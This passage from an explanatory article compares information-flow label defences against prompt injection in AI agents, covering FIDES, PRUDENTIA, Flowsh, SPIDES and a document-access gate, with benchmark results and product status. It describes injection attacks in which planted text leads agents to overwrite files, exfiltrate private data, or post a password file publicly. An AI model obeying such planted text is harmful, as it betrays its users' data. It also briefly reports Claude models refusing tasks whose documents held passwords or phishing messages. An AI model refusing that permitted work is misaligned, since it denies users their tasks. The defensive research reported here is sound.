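FIDES avoids some of these losses by keeping untrusted data in variables. With the checks on, its task completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than the basic agent's with GPT-4o and 16 points higher with o1, averaged over the four settings. It also did better under attack, completing 41.9% of user tasks in Slack with GPT-4o, compared with 9.5% for the basic agent.

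An agent that used the variables perfectly could complete all data-independent tasks, which make up about 95% of the office tasks, 90% of the travel tasks and 57% of the banking and Slack tasks. With o1, FIDES came close to this level in banking and Slack but fell well below it in office and travel. A better model could therefore complete many more office tasks under the same policies.

Some of the successes are accidental, however. In one banking task, the agent had to find the price of a New Year's gift without seeing the transaction descriptions. It picked the only payment dated 1 January, and AgentDojo counted the task as completed.

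### Counting approvals

Kolluri and colleagues argued in February 2026 that comparisons like this are unfair to label checks. An agent without label checks still doesn't act fully on its own, because products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user before many actions. They therefore measured how often each agent would need a person.

For a run τ, let v(τ) be the number of tool calls that need approval. The first measure, the approvals needed, adds up v(τ) over all the tasks the agent completed. The second is the share of all n tasks that the agent finished with at most k approvals each:

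(number of completed tasks with v(τ) ≤ k) / n.

This is the share that the agent finished on its own when k = 0, and the ordinary completion rate when k has no limit.

The researchers ran four agents on AgentDojo. The basic agent needed approval for every consequential call, while the other three needed it only for calls that failed a policy. "Basic with labels" is the basic agent with label checks added, and PRUDENTIA is the version of FIDES that plans around the policies. The approval counts are totals for the whole benchmark, averaged over five repetitions.

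| Model and agent | Tasks completed | Approvals needed | Completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, basic | 62.5% | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| o3-mini, basic with labels | 62.5% | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| o3-mini, FIDES | 64.3% | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| o3-mini, PRUDENTIA | 69.8% | 16.4 | 59.1% |
| o4-mini, basic | 70.1% | 48.6 | 32.8% |
| o4-mini, basic with labels | 70.1% | 34.6 | 42.5% |
| o4-mini, FIDES | 75.7% | 36.8 | 53.2% |
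| o4-mini, PRUDENTIA | 73.2% | 19.2 | 59.4% |

Adding labels to the basic agent cut approvals by about a third without affecting how many tasks it completed. Both models date from early 2025. With GPT-5, released later that year, PRUDENTIA completed 80.0% of the tasks and needed 7.3 approvals in total, compared with 41.3 for FIDES.

The total number of approvals can mislead because it leaves out tasks that the agent failed. With GPT-4o, FIDES needed 7.8 approvals and completed 56.3% of the tasks, while the basic agent with labels needed 39.4 and completed 72.2%. The share of tasks completed with at most k approvals avoids this problem, because failing a task doesn't improve it.

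With o4-mini, the basic agent finished 32.8% of the tasks on its own and 62.9% with at most one approval from the user. PRUDENTIA finished 59.4% on its own and 70.3% with at most one approval. The labels therefore save the user one question on many tasks, which matters if the user has many tasks a day.

These runs contained no attacks, and the researchers assumed that the user would approve every call in a successful run. PRUDENTIA also costs more to run. With GPT-4o, its tokens cost about 4 to 6 cents per task, depending on the setting, compared with about 1 cent or less for the basic agent with labels.

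Kolluri and colleagues tested PRUDENTIA against attacks on WASP, a benchmark with copies of the websites GitLab and Reddit. Planted text diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. It never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals. But the user tasks only involved posting a comment or upvoting a post, and the policies used only the trust check.

### Flowsh on a current model

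Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh in November 2026 with GPT-6.2 Sol. They wrote 17 knowledge-work tasks, such as answering questions from emails and planning a week around a calendar, and 19 attacks on them. They also used Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks without attacks. Each agent ran every test three times.

The tests compared Flowsh with three sandboxes, which limit the files and websites that commands can reach, and with a simple label checker that required approval for every shell command. In one set of runs, an ideal approver rejected every call that an attack had influenced and allowed all others. In a second set, nobody was available to approve calls.

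| Defence | Knowledge tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Knowledge tasks completed, no approver | Successful attacks, no approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 | 94.1% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 | 76.5% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 | 47.1% | 0 of 39 |
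| Simple label checker | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 | 35.3% | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 | 58.8% | 0 of 40 |

Compared with the lax sandbox, Flowsh cut approvals by a factor of 5.8 in the knowledge tasks, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, it cut approvals by a factor of 22.5, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. Some of that loss is unrelated to labels. Of the 86 Terminal-Bench runs that Flowsh failed, 21 needed a program to keep running in the background, and Flowsh closes all programs when a command ends.

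Flowsh's approval prompts were also better timed. In 39 of the 45 attack runs in which the planted text reached the model, Flowsh's first approval prompt was about the attack. A user would have answered an average of 4.1 prompts per attack with the lax sandbox and 1.2 with Flowsh. The test assumed an ideal approver who never gets tired, so it doesn't show how much this would help a real one.

Kim and colleagues also sorted the knowledge tasks by the kind of data they needed. With an approver, all 52 approvals in the completed runs came from tasks that combined untrusted and confidential data. Without an approver, Flowsh completed all 24 runs of the other tasks but only 6 of the 27 runs of tasks that combined the two. This follows from the policy, which lets a request out if it passes either check. Alex's inbox almost always contains both kinds of data, so an email agent would probably save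 fewer approvals than the average suggests.

Flowsh also slowed the agent down, by 17% to 34% over a whole task.

### What the reader check contributes

None of these studies tested the reader check by itself. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so Costa and colleagues had to infer them, and most of the tools in their tests had no reader check. When a tool call had to pass only one of two checks, the software blocked it only if both failed. Requiring the reader check would have blocked those calls too, but the published counts don't separate them from the rest.

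The attacks on Flowsh aren't much more informative. Eleven of the 19 were attempts to overwrite a file, which has nothing to do with readers. The other eight sent private data to the attacker's server, and a label with only two values, public and private, would also stop them. None of the attacks involved sending data to a colleague who may see some private data but not all of it.

The 22.5-fold reduction on Terminal-Bench has even less to do with the reader check. Kim and colleagues labelled the task files trusted and public, so the check would have let an agent send their contents anywhere.

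In one harmless run, the agent had to send a meeting invitation, but it had taken the date from an email that the invitees weren't allowed to read. Because of the reader check, it asked the user to confirm the date instead of sending the invitation. Nobody was there to answer, so the run counted as a failure.

MicroNet, an October 2026 benchmark by Zverev and colleagues, was built with reader sets from the start. It has 470 pages across 28 linked websites, with 56 user tasks and 56 attacks. The researchers labelled the elements on the 16 sites that the user trusts and treated everything on the others as untrusted and public. Their browser agent, SPIDES, hides text that would narrow the context's reader set. FIDES didn't do this in its tests. SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the user tasks with five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. No attack succeeded,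 even though the researchers let the attacker choose the model's output whenever planted text reached the model.

Some Claude models refused to continue when a task's documents contained passwords or phishing messages. SPIDES avoided some of these refusals by keeping the documents out of the main model's context. As a result, it unexpectedly completed more tasks with Claude Opus 5.5 than an agent with no defence did.

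However, UCM+, another defence in the comparison, also blocked all the attacks. It hides untrusted text but has no rule about who may read private data, so the result doesn't show that reader sets were necessary. Because MicroNet's readers are websites, the benchmark also can't test whether an agent sends Priya's figures to Marco within the same mail service.

The four studies also don't measure the first kind of leak, in which the agent sends private information to the wrong person by mistake, without any attacker. In the runs without attacks, the researchers counted completed tasks and approvals but not these leaks. Researchers studying models' own judgement have measured them, and Shim and colleagues measured leaks to particular people, but their system adds a model that inspects the content. A direct test would give an agent an inbox where every email has different readers, then count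 leaks and blocked messages with the reader check compulsory and with it switched off.

### A gate tested by another group

The closest independent test is in *Privacy Conductor*, a paper from Tennessee Technological University. It describes a program that decides which internal documents a model may receive when someone asks it a question. Someone in authority writes the policy and code applies it, so the model receives only documents that the person asking is already allowed to see. This program checks the model's input, while the reader check covers its output. Both rest on the assumption that code can apply a list of permissions more reliably than a model can.

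The researchers tried 2,520 combinations of a requester and a document from an invented set of clinical records. The program followed its policy in every case, as ordinary code should. They then had six language models, in seven configurations, label the documents, and every configuration made the access decisions worse. When a model labelled the same documents five times with an identical request, between 13 and 124 decisions changed, or about 0.5% to 5% of the total.

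For an email agent, this is a good reason to take reader sets from headers, member lists and file permissions. Using a model to guess the readers of an unlabelled document would bring back the unpredictability that the check is meant to remove.

### Products and prototypes

Developers can already use label checks, but mostly with coarser labels than reader sets. Microsoft's Agent Framework has included an implementation of FIDES since version 1.3.0. Microsoft announced it as an experimental feature on 20 May in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). It works only in Python, although Microsoft says a .NET version is coming.

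The feature's three confidentiality levels can't be used to distinguish between individual readers such as Priya and Marco, but they are enough for Microsoft's example, in which an agent sorts bug reports for a software project. In one report, an attacker has planted an instruction to open a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment. The agent is allowed to open the file, but doing so makes its context private. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the post is blocked.

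A developer can also run the feature without blocking anything, to see how labels spread through an existing agent before turning on enforcement. The May announcement warned that output from a tool with no label would count as both trusted and public, but in Microsoft's current documentation the default is untrusted.

GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, has experimental support too, which users turn on by starting the program with `FIDES_IFC=true`. According to Microsoft, it so far enforces policies only for selected tools from GitHub's own server. That server sends labels only if the developer requests them. The May 2026 version of the labelling code on pkg.go.dev leaves enforcement to a separate service. A later version also covers results such as commits, gists and notifications.

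Microsoft's open-source gateway provides full reader sets. It supports selected tools in Work IQ, Microsoft's set of servers for office data such as mail and Teams. Microsoft presents the gateway as a prototype for experiments. Kim and colleagues used the gateway in November 2026 to label the emails, messages and calendar entries in their tests of Flowsh.

Copilot's preview feature for Teams group chats is probably the closest thing to a reader check for ordinary office workers. For agents that send messages through many services, the labels would have to work across companies. Microsoft says it will work with the developers of the Model Context Protocol on a proposal to add labels and policies to the standard.
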